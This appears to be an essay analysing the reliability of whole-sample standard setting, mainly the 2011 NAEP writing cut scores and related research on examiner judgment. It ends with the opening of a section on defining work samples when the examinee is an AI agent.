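The process report by Bay and colleagues lists the first-round votes on the 22 shared pairs of essays, which panelists cast before seeing anyone else's results. We calculated from these votes that two panelists chosen at random put the same pair in the same level 54 percent of the time in grade 8 and 55 percent in grade 12. If panelists had assigned levels at random, using each level as often as they actually did, they would have agreed about 28 percent of the time in grade 8 and 27 percent in grade 12.

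Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by the largest value it could have had. For grade 8 it is (0.54 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28), or 0.36, and for grade 12 it is 0.38. These values are low for a decision about an individual student. But this version of kappa counts a disagreement between Basic and Proficient as heavily as one between Below Basic and Advanced, and nearly all the disagreements were between neighboring levels. Two panelists were more than one level apart only 2.5 percent of the time in grade 8 and 4 percent in grade 12.

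A few samples divided the panel badly. One eighth grader's essays had the fifth or sixth highest score in the set of 50, depending on the group. One panelist put them in Below Basic, seven in Basic, 16 in Proficient and three in Advanced. By contrast, all 28 grade 12 panelists put the weakest shared pair in Below Basic.

The order of the samples may partly explain even this much agreement. Panelists could classify the essays in any order, but the software listed them from the highest score to the lowest, so a panelist who was unsure about a pair could look at the pairs listed next to it. The committees sorting portfolios did the same once they had worked out the order.

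### Whether panelists converge

After the first round, the organizers had each panel discuss some of the samples that panelists had spread over many levels or split evenly between two, and some whose majority vote didn't fit the votes on neighboring samples. Panelists then classified the same 50 pairs again, with their earlier choices already filled in. For the third round they had 50 new pairs, because the pilot study had shown that 15 pairs near each cut score were too few for a stable result.

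Bay and colleagues report the typical distance between a panelist's own cut score and the panel's, in points on the 300-point scale:

| Cut score | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 8 Basic | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Grade 8 Proficient | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| Grade 8 Advanced | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| Grade 12 Basic | 10 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Grade 12 Proficient | 14 | 7.5 | 7 |
| Grade 12 Advanced | 7.5 | 8.5 | 4 |

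The paper calls these figures mean distances, but they are almost certainly medians. All of them are whole numbers or halves, which would be very unlikely for means over 27 or 28 people. One small group of panelists also has a distance of zero. If that were a mean, everyone in the group would have had the same cut score, but the group's standard error is 3 points. If the figures are medians, about half the panelists were further from the panel's cut score than the table shows.

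The drop from round 1 to round 2 is weak evidence of a shared standard, because by then panelists had discussed some of the samples, had seen where everyone's cut scores fell, and were revising their own earlier votes. Round 3 is a better test because nobody had classified those essays before. All six distances in round 3 were still smaller than in round 1, although two were larger than in round 2.

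The test is imperfect, though, because panelists could have relied on memory. After round 2, they saw a list of the samples with the level that the panel's cut scores would give each one. The organizers chose the new samples in the same way, spread evenly over the same range, and again listed them from highest to lowest. A panelist who remembered that the top few samples had counted as Advanced could have roughly reproduced the panel's cut score without understanding the level descriptions any better.

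The same panelists also arrived at different cut scores in the third round. In grade 8, the cut score for Advanced fell from 220 to 211, and 18 of the 27 panelists lowered their own. In grade 12, it fell from 213 to 210, and 20 of the 28 lowered theirs. The new essays may have caused these drops. But panelists had also just learned that only 1.3 percent of eighth graders and 2.6 percent of twelfth graders would reach Advanced, and some may have decided this was too few.

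### Two groups in the same meeting

These are the median cut scores for group A and group B:

| Cut score | Round 1, A and B | Round 3, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 8 Basic | 120 and 122 | 115 and 123 |
| Grade 8 Proficient | 172 and 171 | 173 and 172 |
| Grade 8 Advanced | 221 and 216 | 211 and 212 |
| Grade 12 Basic | 119 and 121 | 122 and 120 |
| Grade 12 Proficient | 176 and 163 | 175 and 170 |
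| Grade 12 Advanced | 220 and 212 | 209 and 210 |

The groups' final cut scores are close, apart from grade 8 Basic and perhaps grade 12 Proficient. The grade 8 groups nearly agreed about Basic in round 1 but moved apart later. Under group A's final cut score, 84 percent of eighth graders would reach Basic, compared with 78 percent under group B's.

The first-round cut scores are better evidence of what an independent panel would do. Bay and colleagues acknowledge a criticism that the two groups weren't independent, because they received the same feedback between rounds and shared some of the writing tasks. The groups also trained together. In round 1, before any feedback, the two grade 12 groups set cut scores for Proficient that were 13 points apart. Group A's cut score would have put 24 percent of students at Proficient or above, and group B's 38 percent.

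Bay and colleagues estimate the standard error of each cut score as half the difference between the two groups' scores. Their 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the groups' average. That multiplier suits a standard error estimated from many observations, but here there are only two. In the second round, both grade 12 groups happened to set Basic at 122, so the published interval runs from 122.00 to 122.00, even though a future panel could choose a different score.

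The correct multiplier for two observations is 12.7. Using it would widen the published interval for grade 8 Basic from 111 to 127 to 68 to 170, which reaches almost to the Proficient cut score. Two groups are too few to give a useful interval for a single cut score.

Combining all six cut scores gives a more usable estimate. The typical error, calculated by averaging the squared standard errors and taking the square root, is 3.3 points in round 1 and 2.0 in round 3. This assumes that the six cut scores are about equally hard to set. It also uses less information than six independent comparisons would provide, because the same people set three of the cut scores.

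Two misprints in the technical report could mislead a reader of these results. A table comparing methods of calculation appears to swap the standard errors of the Basic and Advanced cut scores in both grades. Another table repeats the grade 12 groups' second-round Proficient cut scores, 174 and 167, in the Advanced row. The process report by Bay and colleagues has what must be the right figures, 218 and 209, but prints them in its chapter on the pilot study, under a heading that attributes them to the pilot.

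### Tables of four or five people

Within each group, panelists sat at three tables of four or five and discussed the work there. Bay and colleagues give separate results for all six tables in each grade. These are the lowest and highest third-round cut scores, with the share of students who would reach the level under each:

| Cut score | Lowest table | Highest table |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 8 Basic | 112 (86%) | 129 (73%) |
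| Grade 8 Proficient | 165 (35%) | 179 (21%) |
| Grade 8 Advanced | 200 (7.1%) | 219 (1.4%) |
| Grade 12 Basic | 117 (82%) | 124 (77%) |
| Grade 12 Proficient | 165 (35%) | 175 (25%) |
| Grade 12 Advanced | 206 (4.2%) | 210 (3.2%) |

One grade 8 table of panelists set a cut score that would have put five times as many students in the Advanced level as another table's, even after three rounds, two sets of feedback and a long discussion of what the levels mean.

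The tables differed in how much of the scale they assigned to Proficient, as well as in strictness. The grade 8 table with the lowest cut score for Advanced also had the lowest for Basic and the highest for Proficient. Proficient covered 21 points at that table, from 179 to 200, and 54 points at another, from 165 to 219. The panelists at these tables seem to have had different ideas of how wide a range of performance counts as Proficient, which a single measure of strictness would miss.

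Groups this small should vary by about this much. In round 3, the standard deviation among tables averaged about 5 points across the six cut scores. Dividing by the square root of six gives an error of about 2.1 points for a whole panel, close to the 2.0 from comparing the two groups. For round 1, the same calculation gives 3.1 points, and comparing the groups gives 3.3. The bootstrap gives about 3.0 points for round 3.

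These figures all suggest that a cut score set by a panel of 27 or 28 people has a standard error of 2 or 3 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation of students' scores. If the standard error is 3 points, a range of two standard errors either side of the grade 8 Proficient cut score runs from 167 to 179. About 33 percent of students would reach Proficient with a cut score of 167, and 21 percent with a cut score of 179. A second panel's cut score would have its own error, so the two panels' cut scores could easily be 8 points apart.

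The earlier exercises also show that larger panels set more repeatable cut scores. Plake and Hambleton's groups of three or four members in Pennsylvania disagreed by most of a point on a single 4-point question. Evaluators who can recruit only four or five experts can expect errors closer to those of one table than of the full panel.

A cut score may depend on who is on the panel as well as how many people are on it. In grade 8, the median Proficient cut score was 168 among the 16 teachers, 176 among the five other educators and 181 among the six members of the public. The differences were smaller in grade 12, where the medians were 167, 175 and 171. Some of the groups were so small that these differences could be due to chance. But if teachers really are more lenient, changing the mix of occupations on a panel would change the cut score, even if the new panelists were as careful as the old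 ones.

### Three meetings, three results

The estimates so far come from panels that had the same training at the same meeting. In the 2011 study, two trial meetings held shortly before the real one produced very different cut scores.

The pilot study, in November 2011, had 18 panelists for each grade. Bay and colleagues report that its final cut scores put 76 percent of eighth graders and 66 percent of twelfth graders at Proficient or above, figures higher than any they had seen in more than 20 years of setting these levels. The project's advisers recommended a review of the level descriptions, and the organizers had them rewritten.

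On January 27, 2012, 37 people tested the rewritten descriptions at a one-day meeting in New Hampshire. They went through shorter training and a single round of classification. The real panels met in St. Louis eleven days later. In the first round, all three sets of panelists classified the same essays. The trial results use a disguised scale, but subtracting 99 points in grade 8 and 416 in grade 12 converts them to the reporting scale. These are the first-round cut scores for Proficient, with the share of students at or above them:

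| Meeting | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|
| November pilot | 124 (77%) | 140 (63%) |
| January trial | 142 (60%) | 127 (75%) |
| February panels | 171 (28%) | 170 (30%) |

The gaps between meetings are far larger than a standard error of 2 or 3 points could explain. The bootstrap error for the pilot's final grade 8 Proficient cut score was 1.4 points, yet the February panel's final cut score was 47 points higher. The pilot panelists had come to agree well on a standard, but the next full panel didn't share it.

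Bay and colleagues found no sign that the way they ran the pilot had affected the cut scores, which left the descriptions as the likely cause. But the descriptions seem unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in January panelists using the new wording still put 60 percent of eighth graders at Proficient or above, and put a higher share of twelfth graders there than in the pilot. The organizers changed the descriptions again before February, but Bay and colleagues call those changes minor.

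The panelists differed too. Most January panelists had worked as scorers for the testing company and lived within 50 miles of its office, while the February panelists came from around the country. Some January panelists thought they could have classified the work better if they had seen an example of each level, which suggests that they were trying to apply an existing standard rather than set one.

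Training varied between meetings and between rooms. In the pilot, the grade 8 facilitator edited students' essays while reading them aloud, so panelists weren't judging exactly what the students had written. In January, the grade 12 facilitator told panelists the papers' scores during the discussion and said what he thought some of the scores should have been.

The order of the samples also changed, from weakest first in the pilot to strongest first in February. At an earlier trial, some panelists had complained that reading weak work first lowered their expectations. If it did, the essays that followed would have looked better and the cut scores would have been lower, as they were in the pilot. The organizers considered showing half the panel each order, which would have tested this, but decided against it, partly because it would have been hard to arrange.

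We can't tell how much each of these changes contributed. But a program that reports only agreement within a meeting will miss all their effects, because everyone there has the same descriptions, facilitators and order of samples.

Panelists' opinions of the results wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Between 72 and 89 percent of the pilot panelists said that the share of students reaching each level matched their expectations. In February, about a third as many eighth graders were at Proficient or above, yet between 81 and 93 percent of panelists said the shares matched their expectations.

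### Old essays under new descriptions

The organizers could check whether the standard had changed because they had students' essays from the previous NAEP writing test, given in 2007 with cut scores from 1998. After each of the two main meetings, they asked panelists to classify 50 pairs of the 2007 essays using the 2011 level descriptions. Students' writing might have improved by 2011, but this could not affect the 2007 essays, so any difference from their original classifications had to come from the standard.

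The pilot panelists' classifications implied that 76 percent of the eighth graders tested in 2007 were Proficient or better, while the official figure was 33 percent. In grade 12, the figures were 74 and 24 percent. These results ruled out better writing as the reason for the pilot's low cut scores and helped persuade the organizers to rewrite the descriptions.

The February panelists' classifications were much closer to the official ones. Bay and colleagues compare them with the levels that the essays would have had in 2007, based on estimates of each student's score. These are the percentages for grade 8:

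| Level in 2007 | Below Basic | Basic | Proficient | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below Basic | 89 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Basic | 34 | 58 | 8 | 0 |
| Proficient | 1 | 19 | 52 | 27 |
| Advanced | 0 | 0 | 6 | 94 |

The last row describes a single pair of essays, which 15 of 16 panelists called Advanced. Across all the samples, the panelists' classifications matched the 2007 levels 64 percent of the time in grade 8 and 66 percent in grade 12. Pairs of panelists agreed less often than that in the first round of the main study, so the match is about as good as could be expected.

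The mismatches followed a pattern, though. Panelists moved about a third of the old Basic work down to Below Basic and about a quarter of the old Proficient work up to Advanced. Bay and colleagues then turned the panelists' classifications into cut scores and applied them to all the 2007 essays. In grade 8, 17 or 25 percent of the work that had counted as Proficient fell to Basic, depending on how they estimated students' scores. In grade 12, none of the Proficient work fell, and 5 or 8 percent rose to Advanced.

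Bay and colleagues conclude that students performed about the same under both sets of descriptions. This seems fair for grade 12 but generous for grade 8, where the bar for Proficient had clearly risen.

The February test of whether a standard can last from 1998 to 2012 also wasn't blind. The organizers already knew that the first descriptions had given results far from the 2007 ones, and they had revised the wording, the training and the order of the samples. If the February results had been just as far off, the organizers would probably have revised the process again. The study is better evidence that old work can reveal a shift in the standard, and any program that keeps a set of classified samples can make the same check.

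### Another method

To compare methods fairly, organizers need similar panels to set cut scores for the same test at the same time. NAEP did this in July 1998, while choosing a method for its new writing test. Loomis and colleagues describe a two-day field trial in Iowa City with 40 panelists in four groups of ten. Two groups used a whole-sample method called booklet classification, and each of their panelists sorted 40 booklets. The other two groups judged the writing tasks one at a time.

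The second method was new, and NAEP named it after its inventor, Mark Reckase. Panelists first estimated the average mark that borderline students would earn on each task. They then copied their estimates onto a chart with a row for each point on the score scale, which showed the mark that students with that score could expect on each task. If a panelist's estimates were consistent, they all fell in one row. If a panelist had been harsh about persuasive writing, those estimates fell in a different row from the rest. After a second round of estimates, each panelist chose one row as the cut score for each level.

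One group using each method learned after every round what share of students would reach each level, and the other learned this only at the end. Nobody had this information in the first round, so the first-round differences between groups using the same method come from the panelists and, for the booklets, from the particular samples each person read. The scale had a mean of 155 and a standard deviation of 14:

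| Group | Round | Basic | Proficient | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booklets, A | 1 | 128.1 | 157.1 | 194.5 |
| Booklets, B | 1 | 129.7 | 160.6 | 187.1 |
| Tasks, C | 1 | 138.5 | 179.4 | 217.5 |
| Tasks, D | 1 | 123.1 | 164.6 | 211.3 |
| Booklets, A | 2 | 131.6 | 156.8 | 196.5 |
| Booklets, B | 2 | 131.5 | 154.3 | 190.0 |
| Tasks, C | 2 | 134.1 | 167.5 | 202.9 |
| Tasks, D | 2 | 124.8 | 166.3 | 213.5 |

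In round 1, the two booklet groups' cut scores differed by 1.6, 3.5 and 7.4 points, and the two task groups' by 15.4, 14.8 and 6.2 points. Group C's cut score would have put 3.6 percent of students at Proficient or above. Group D's would have put 25.5 percent there, even though both groups had the same training and neither had seen any results.

Individual panelists' cut scores also tended to be closer together when they sorted booklets. The standard deviation of their first-round cut scores averaged about 10 points, compared with 13 for the task groups. With that much spread and ten panelists in each group, two booklet groups would typically differ by 4.6 points and two task groups by 5.9. The booklet groups differed by about the expected amount, and the task groups by about twice the expected amount. This favors the whole-sample method, but there was only one pair of groups for each method,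 and another pair might have come out differently.

The methods also led to different standards. In the second round, Proficient cut scores averaged 155.6 for the booklet groups and 166.9 for the task groups. About half of students would have been Proficient or better under the booklet groups' average, and about a fifth under the task groups' average. This 11-point gap is much larger than the 1- or 2-point gap between groups using the same method.

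The method of calculation could account for all of the difference between the booklet groups' lower cut scores and group C's, so the difference doesn't show that people expect less of a student when they read the whole booklet. The booklet groups' figures come from the weighted combination. Cubic regression on group A's classifications gave 167.4, almost the same as the 167.5 that group C reached by judging tasks. A program can't say whether the two methods set different standards until it has settled how to turn classifications into a number.

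The direction of the difference also varies between studies. In earlier studies, booklet classification had produced higher cut scores than judging tasks, and panelists often classified no booklets as Advanced. In the 1998 trial, booklet classification produced lower Advanced cut scores. Loomis and colleagues think this probably happened because panelists saw the booklets in order from lowest to highest score and knew that the last ones had the best scores.

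Panelists also changed their cut scores when they learned what share of students would reach them. Group D had kept its Proficient cut score at about 166 for three rounds. After learning that only 22 percent of students would reach it, the group recommended 154.4, which 53 percent would reach. The final recommendations averaged 157.0 for the booklet groups and 159.7 for the task groups, so most of the gap between the methods had disappeared. The panelists may have converged on a share of students that seemed reasonable, regardless of how they judged the writing.

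The trial had other weaknesses. The organizers squeezed a five-day process into two days and used essays from 1992 with level descriptions written for 1998. Loomis and colleagues say the numerical results don't meet the requirements for a real standard-setting exercise.

Different methods of judging tasks also disagree with each other, so they don't provide a fixed benchmark. In the first 1998 writing trial, about 83 percent of students reached Basic when panelists estimated average marks, compared with nearly 90 percent under Item Score String Estimation, the whole-mark method that set the Basic cut score too low.

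On this evidence, whole-sample cut scores are at least as repeatable as those set by judging tasks, provided the second panel has the same descriptions, training, order of samples and calculation. The 1998 booklet groups agreed better than the task groups, and the 2011 panels had errors of only a few points. But changing those conditions moved cut scores by 10 points or more in 1998, and by more than 40 points between the 2011 pilot and the final panels. To find its real margin of error, a program would need to train two panels separately, with different facilitators, and compare their cut scores before telling either panel the results.

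## What panelists respond to in a whole sample

Two panels may set the same cut score because they interpret the level descriptions the same way, or because both give extra credit for long answers and correct spelling. Agreement figures don't show which reason applies. To find out what judges respond to, researchers have collected many people's grades on the same work, or changed one feature of the work and checked whether the judgments changed.

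### Readers left to themselves

*Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) collected grades from 53 readers on 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers had them use nine grades but left the grading otherwise uncontrolled so that differences of opinion would show. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94 percent received seven or more. The median correlation between two readers was .31, so one reader's grades typically explained about a tenth of the variation in another's.

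The 94 percent figure makes the disagreement look worse than it is, because 53 people graded the papers. Even if only 2 percent of readers would give a paper a certain grade, the chance that at least one of the 53 will is about two in three. The correlation isn't inflated or lowered by the number of readers, and at .31 it is low enough that one untrained reader's grade is a poor predictor of another's.

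Averaging grades across readers makes them much more consistent. If the grades of every pair of readers correlate at r, the average grades of two separate groups of k readers should correlate at kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). If r is .31, the correlation should be .64 for groups of four and .88 for groups of 16. This is one reason a panel can set a repeatable cut score even when its members disagree about individual samples. But averaging does not cancel preferences that readers share.

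Diederich and colleagues then looked for readers whose grades rose and fell together, and found five "schools of thought". *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985* (Haswell and Elliot, 2019) lists them as ideas, form, flavor, mechanics and wording. A reader who cares most about ideas and one who cares most about mechanics can each grade consistently and still disagree about a well-argued essay full of errors. The readers also shared a substantial core of agreement on general merit.

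The mix of professions may have contributed to the disagreement. *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (Torgerson and Green, 1950) found considerable agreement among 20 English essay readers on 38 essays, with only weak signs of separate schools of thought, which could have been due to chance. A panel that includes members of the public, as the NAEP panels did, probably brings in a wider range of priorities than a panel of English teachers.

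### Training and scoring guides

Diederich had described a remedy in 1946, based on essay exams at the University of Chicago. Readers first marked the same four or five papers and compared results, then two readers marked each essay independently. If they differed, they reread it together and agreed on a compromise. According to Haswell and Elliot, Diederich expected that readers with common standards would need to reread only one paper in ten or twelve.

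From 1940, examiners in Devon, England, had four teachers quickly mark each child's essay by general impression, then averaged the four marks. Averaging relies on readers' differences canceling out, whereas training makes the readers more alike. If a program recruits lawyers and business people for their different views, it loses some of those views by training everyone to value the same things.

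*Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking?* (2010) describes an experiment with examiners of an English school psychology exam. Training in marking, which the British call standardization, made both new and experienced examiners more accurate on short answers and structured essays, and the improvement carried over to very similar questions. Adding a face-to-face meeting may have brought a small benefit.

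Those examiners had a mark scheme, whereas a panelist deciding where Proficient begins has only a general description. The 2011 NAEP panelists had training and written descriptions, but their first-round kappa was still below .4. Examples may not replace people's own standards either. Baird (2000), in *Are examination standards all in the head?*, ran experiments with examiners of A levels, the exams English students take at 18. Benton and Bramley (2015), in *The use of evidence in setting and maintaining standards*, report that the results are usually interpreted to mean that examiners relied more on their own mental model of the standard than on example work. Benton and Bramley add that examiners would be much less likely to do this if they had to compare pieces of work directly.

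### Surface features and halo effects

A halo effect occurs when one feature of a piece of work influences a reader's opinion of the rest. *The effect of manipulating features of examinees' scripts on their perceived quality* (Bramley, 2012) tested whether several features of scripts (students' completed exams) affect how good examiners think they are. The scripts came from a chemistry exam for 16-year-olds, with 39 short questions worth 60 marks in total. Bramley's colleagues copied out 40 scripts by hand, making two versions of each that differed in one feature but had the same handwriting and the same, or very nearly the same, total mark. Six experienced examiners ranked the scripts in packs of four, without knowing the marks or that there were two versions.

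Bramley turned the rankings into a scale of perceived quality, much as analysts do with pairwise comparisons, and expressed each effect in marks:

| Feature of the favored version | Average advantage in marks |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers instead of blanks | 2.1 |
| More marks from "good chemistry" questions | 1.6 |
| More marks from hard questions, fewer from easy ones | 1.4 |
| Better spelling, grammar and punctuation | 1.1 |

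Each figure comes from only ten pairs of scripts and has a standard error of about 0.7, so the effect of better English could be due to chance, but the effect of blanks is less likely to be. Although wrong answers earn no marks, a script with every space filled looked about 2 marks better than one with gaps. If organizers happened to choose scripts with many blanks, a panel applying the same standard would set the cut score about 2 marks higher.

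The examiners couldn't reliably report this influence. Two thought blanks gave a worse impression than wrong answers, and two suggested the opposite. They broadly agreed that the quality of English shouldn't count, though some recognized it was hard to ignore. Asking panelists what influenced them is therefore a weak check, particularly for features they know they should disregard.

Handwriting can also affect how some readers grade. In 1972, Huck and Bounds found that readers with neat handwriting gave higher grades to neat essays, while readers with messy handwriting did not. In a 1979 experiment, Chase varied the handwriting of essays with identical content and gave raters different expectations of the students. Raters who expected a strong student graded more generously, especially when the writing was hard to read. Raters can still have such expectations when the work is typed, and in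 a portfolio the first good piece could create them.

### One strong part and one weak part

In *The effect of scripts' profiles upon comparability judgements*, Rushton (2012) asked ten A-level examiners, five in English Literature and five in Chemistry, to compare students' work on two exam units. Some students had the same grade on both units, such as two Bs, while others had an A on one and a C on the other. When the total marks were equal, the literature examiners preferred the uneven work in 102 of 169 comparisons. The chemistry examiners preferred it in 92 of 180, about as often as expected by chance.

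The literature result is statistically significant by Rushton's test, but the test treats every comparison as independent. Five examiners judged the same few dozen scripts, so a handful of impressive ones could account for much of the preference.

Examiners in other subjects have shown the opposite preference. Scharaschkin and Baird (2000), in *The effects of consistency of performance on A-level examiners' judgements of standards*, found that Biology examiners judged inconsistent work less worthy of a grade than work of average or high consistency. Sociology examiners preferred very consistent work to work of average consistency. These examiners judged scripts against a grade, which is closer to what a Body of Work panelist does than choosing between two scripts. The studies also defined unevenness differently, across questions within one paper for Scharaschkin and Baird and across whole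 units for Rushton.

Panelists' judgments also depend on which part of the sample is weak. Five of Bramley's six examiners thought good answers to hard questions outweighed poor answers to easy ones, which they could attribute to slips. Rushton's chemistry examiners all said they gave more attention to one unit than the other, and one called the favored unit a more realistic indicator of "real ability". In 78 of 120 comparisons between scripts with different totals, these examiners preferred the script with the lower total. Rushton had no clear explanation but suggested that they may have been judging particular questions or skills, in which case they were not judging the whole sample.

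Such differences are invisible if organizers leave uneven work out. Suppose three panelists read pairs of essays marked from 1 to 6 and all think that 4 is good enough for Proficient. One goes by the average, one by the stronger essay and one by the weaker:

| Marks | Goes by average | Goes by stronger essay | Goes by weaker essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | Basic | Basic | Basic |
| 4 and 4 | Proficient | Proficient | Proficient |
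| 5 and 3 | Proficient | Proficient | Basic |
| 5 and 2 | Basic | Proficient | Basic |

The three panelists agree completely about the even pairs. On each uneven pair, one panelist disagrees with the other two, so only one of the three pairings of panelists agrees. If half of ordinary students' work is uneven, agreement on ordinary work is 67 percent, but it would be 100 percent in a meeting that used only even samples.

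Real panelists won't follow such strict rules, but the same thing will happen to a lesser degree whenever they weigh strengths and weaknesses differently. Rushton cites earlier research in which few students had even results. The Massachusetts panelists and those who worked with Olson and colleagues judged consistent work chosen by the organizers, so their agreement reflects the easier part of the job. A program could include uneven samples and report agreement on them separately.

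### Allowing for difficulty

A panelist who reads a modest answer to a hard question has to decide how much to allow for the difficulty. In the 1980s, examiners in England and Wales were preparing for new exams with easier and harder papers in the same subject. *Grade awarding judgements in differentiated examinations* (Good and Cresswell, 1988) found that when examiners set the grade boundaries, a higher proportion of students generally reached a given grade on the easier papers, because the examiners hadn't allowed enough for the difference in difficulty.

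In trial History and Physics exams from the same period, 99 students took three papers, so each could get a grade by an easier and a harder route. Of these, 66 got the same grade both ways, 27 did better by the easier route and six did better by the harder one. The examiners seemed unwilling to demand a much higher share of the marks on easy questions than on hard ones.

In each subject, two teams of four examiners set the boundaries independently. The teams were within three marks of each other on 12 of the 16 boundaries, on papers worth 50 to 100 marks. So a second panel would have confirmed the first panel's boundaries without revealing that both panels were lenient toward easier papers.

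Benton and Bramley argue that later writers have overstated this evidence. The papers differed greatly in difficulty, the system was new, and Good and Cresswell hoped that examiners would improve with experience. Examiners might cope well with the smaller differences in difficulty between one year's exam and the next.

A later experiment supports a milder version of the original finding. Benton, Leech and Hughes (2020), in *Does comparative judgement of scripts provide an effective means of maintaining standards in mathematics?*, split one mathematics exam into two halves worth 50 marks each. The 16,345 students who took it averaged 30.2 on the first half and 25.2 on the second, so the second was 5 marks harder. Without seeing the marks, six experienced markers compared 300 pairs of half-scripts, each pair containing one from the first half and one from the second.

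All six treated the second half as harder. When two half-scripts had equal marks, they chose the one from the harder half about 80 percent of the time. But their choices implied a difference of only 3.4 marks (95 percent confidence interval 2.4 to 4.3), so they allowed for about two-thirds of the real difference. If the pass mark on the easier half were 25, a fair pass mark on the harder half would be about 20, but these judgments would set it between 21 and 22. Benton and colleagues also mention an English literature exam on which examiners seem to have adjusted better for difficulty.

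### Order and discussion

Meadows and Billington list contrast effects among the sources of bias in marking. An average essay can look good after a poor one and weak after an excellent one. Shuffling the samples for each panelist doesn't prevent contrast effects, but it keeps them from biasing the whole panel in the same direction. Rushton gave each examiner the comparisons in a different order for this reason.

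Order also matters within a long sample. Gardiner (2004), in *The Impact of Essay Features on Initial Impressions and Final Assessments of Writing Quality*, describes the objection that raters read quickly and let their first impression of an essay decide its score. Organizers could test for an order effect by giving half the panel a portfolio with its strongest piece first and the other half the same portfolio with that piece last. If the two halves classify the portfolio differently, the panelists are responding partly to the arrangement.

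Information from other people can also change judgments. Bramley notes that it isn't unusual for examiners who know the marks to judge a script worthier of a grade than one with a higher total. But such reversals are far less common, and smaller, than when the marks are hidden. Benton and Bramley describe a committee setting grade boundaries that didn't notice its statistics about the expected results had been wrongly calculated, and the error at first badly distorted the grades. Another committee noticed the same mistake. Benton and Bramley attribute the failure to pressure on examiners to stay close to the statistics, not to an inability to judge the work. This is another reason to give most weight to the classifications panelists make before any discussion or feedback.

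### When the sample holds only one or two tasks

Panelists can judge the work in front of them fairly and still misjudge the student, who might have done much better or worse on another task. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, measured how much this matters using generalizability theory, which divides the variation in scores among its sources, such as the people tested, the tasks and the raters.

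The largest source of error was the person-by-task interaction, in which one student does well on the first task and badly on the second while another does the reverse. Shavelson and colleagues found this in three tests of school science and mathematics and two of military jobs. The tasks ranged from finding out which paper towel absorbs most water to setting up a helicopter landing zone. Reliability here runs from 0 to 1 and refers to ranking people:

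| Test | Variation from person-by-task interaction | Reliability with one task and one rater | Tasks needed for .80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 82% | .15 | 23 |
| School mathematics | 49% | .21 | 15 |
| California school science | 48% | .32 | 8 |
| Navy machinists | 60% | .19 | 17 |
| Marine riflemen | 55% | .12 | 35 |

The choice of rater made almost no difference to the scores. The formula for averaging readers also applies to averaging tasks, and with two tasks it gives reliabilities of .26, .35 and .48 for the three school tests. Adding raters would hardly raise these figures, because they would all be scoring the same one or two performances.

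The negligible rater effect doesn't apply to standard setting. The raters followed detailed scoring guides and, for the military tasks, marked each step right or wrong. They didn't have to decide what counts as Proficient, which is what panelists disagree about.

Part of the task effect may also come from the day on which students did the task. Most students did each task only once, so an unlucky day looks the same as a weakness on that task. A later paper, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, discusses this problem, which other measurement specialists had pointed out. The same researchers' 1993 data already contained a sign of it. When 26 students did two science tasks in both May and October, 32 percent of the variation came from students being better at one task than the other on both occasions. Another 59 percent came from students whose better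 task changed between May and October.

Students' scores seem to vary less between essays than between science experiments, but still enough to matter. Diederich reported that a quarter of the Chicago students got a different score on a second essay three weeks later, and that scores on different topics never correlated above .55. With a correlation of .55, two essays together would have a reliability of .71 at best. Haswell and Elliot also describe a 1951 study of Edinburgh schoolchildren by Douglas Finlayson, who estimated a reliability of .79 for one essay with three markers and .88 for two essays. The children probably differed more in ability than the Chicago undergraduates did, and they chose their own topics. Both differences would raise Finlayson's figures.

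A panel that classifies a sample of one or two tasks can establish that the work is Proficient, but it has much weaker grounds for calling the student Proficient. To support a claim about the student, the program needs more tasks, preferably completed on more than one occasion.

### What adding up the parts can miss

Defenders of whole-sample judgment argue that the quality of a piece of work can depend on how its parts fit together. Stephen Wiseman, who ran the Devon exam in the late 1940s, had often marked essays feature by feature and found that the obvious best one didn't get the highest mark. "The total gestalt is more than the sum of the parts," Wiseman wrote, using the German word for an overall form. For example, a checklist could give high marks on every line to an essay with good evidence, clear paragraphs and correct grammar, even if its conclusion doesn't follow.

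Early studies differ on whether general impression or marking by features works better. Wiseman found general impression superior, largely because it was more consistent, but readers can be consistent about something unimportant. According to Haswell and Elliot, an earlier study by B. M. D. Cast with 12 teachers and 40 compositions found marking by features slightly better at telling students apart.

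On the chemistry exam, the ranking by Bramley's examiners correlated at .95 with the marks, so adding up the marks lost little of what the examiners saw. One would expect this from 39 short questions that have little to do with each other. Even so, if the scripts were spread evenly from 11 to 50 marks, the typical gap between a script's actual mark and the mark predicted from its ranking would be about 3.5 marks, which is enough to matter near a cut score.

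Judges' choices follow the marks less closely in essay subjects than in mathematics. Benton and colleagues report that the correlation between each judge's choices and the difference in marks ranged from .63 to .82 in mathematics, .33 to .62 in English literature and .24 to .53 in sociology. Judges may be noticing how the parts of an essay work together, which the marks leave out. But the correlations would also be lower if the essay marks were less accurate or the judges less careful.

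Judging work in parts may also change the standard. Benton and Bramley cite a 2002 study by Baird and Scharaschkin in which examiners were harsher when they judged each paper separately than when they judged all of a student's A-level work. If panelists do the same, analytic judgment will tend to produce higher cut scores than Body of Work, even with the same people and level descriptions.

A program could test whether the whole sample contains something the marks miss by having two separate panels judge the same samples and checking whether both rate the same ones higher or lower than their marks would suggest. Random error wouldn't produce that pattern, but a shared liking for fluent writing would, so the program would also need evidence from outside the panels. The Devon essays helped decide which children went to grammar school, and Wiseman thought a proper test of the marks would follow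 those children and see how well they did there.

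## What the work sample would be when the examinee is an AI agent

With a school test, nobody has to ask who the examinee is or what belongs in the work sample. With an AI agent, evaluators have to decide both before a panel can meet. The same model can attempt a task hundreds of times, with different tools and instructions. Each attempt leaves a finished product, working files and a transcript, which is the record of the agent's steps, tool calls and messages. The parts of a Body of Work panel might carry over like this:

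| Part | School test | Agentic task |
|---|---|---|
| Examinee | One student | A model with particular tools, instructions and budget |
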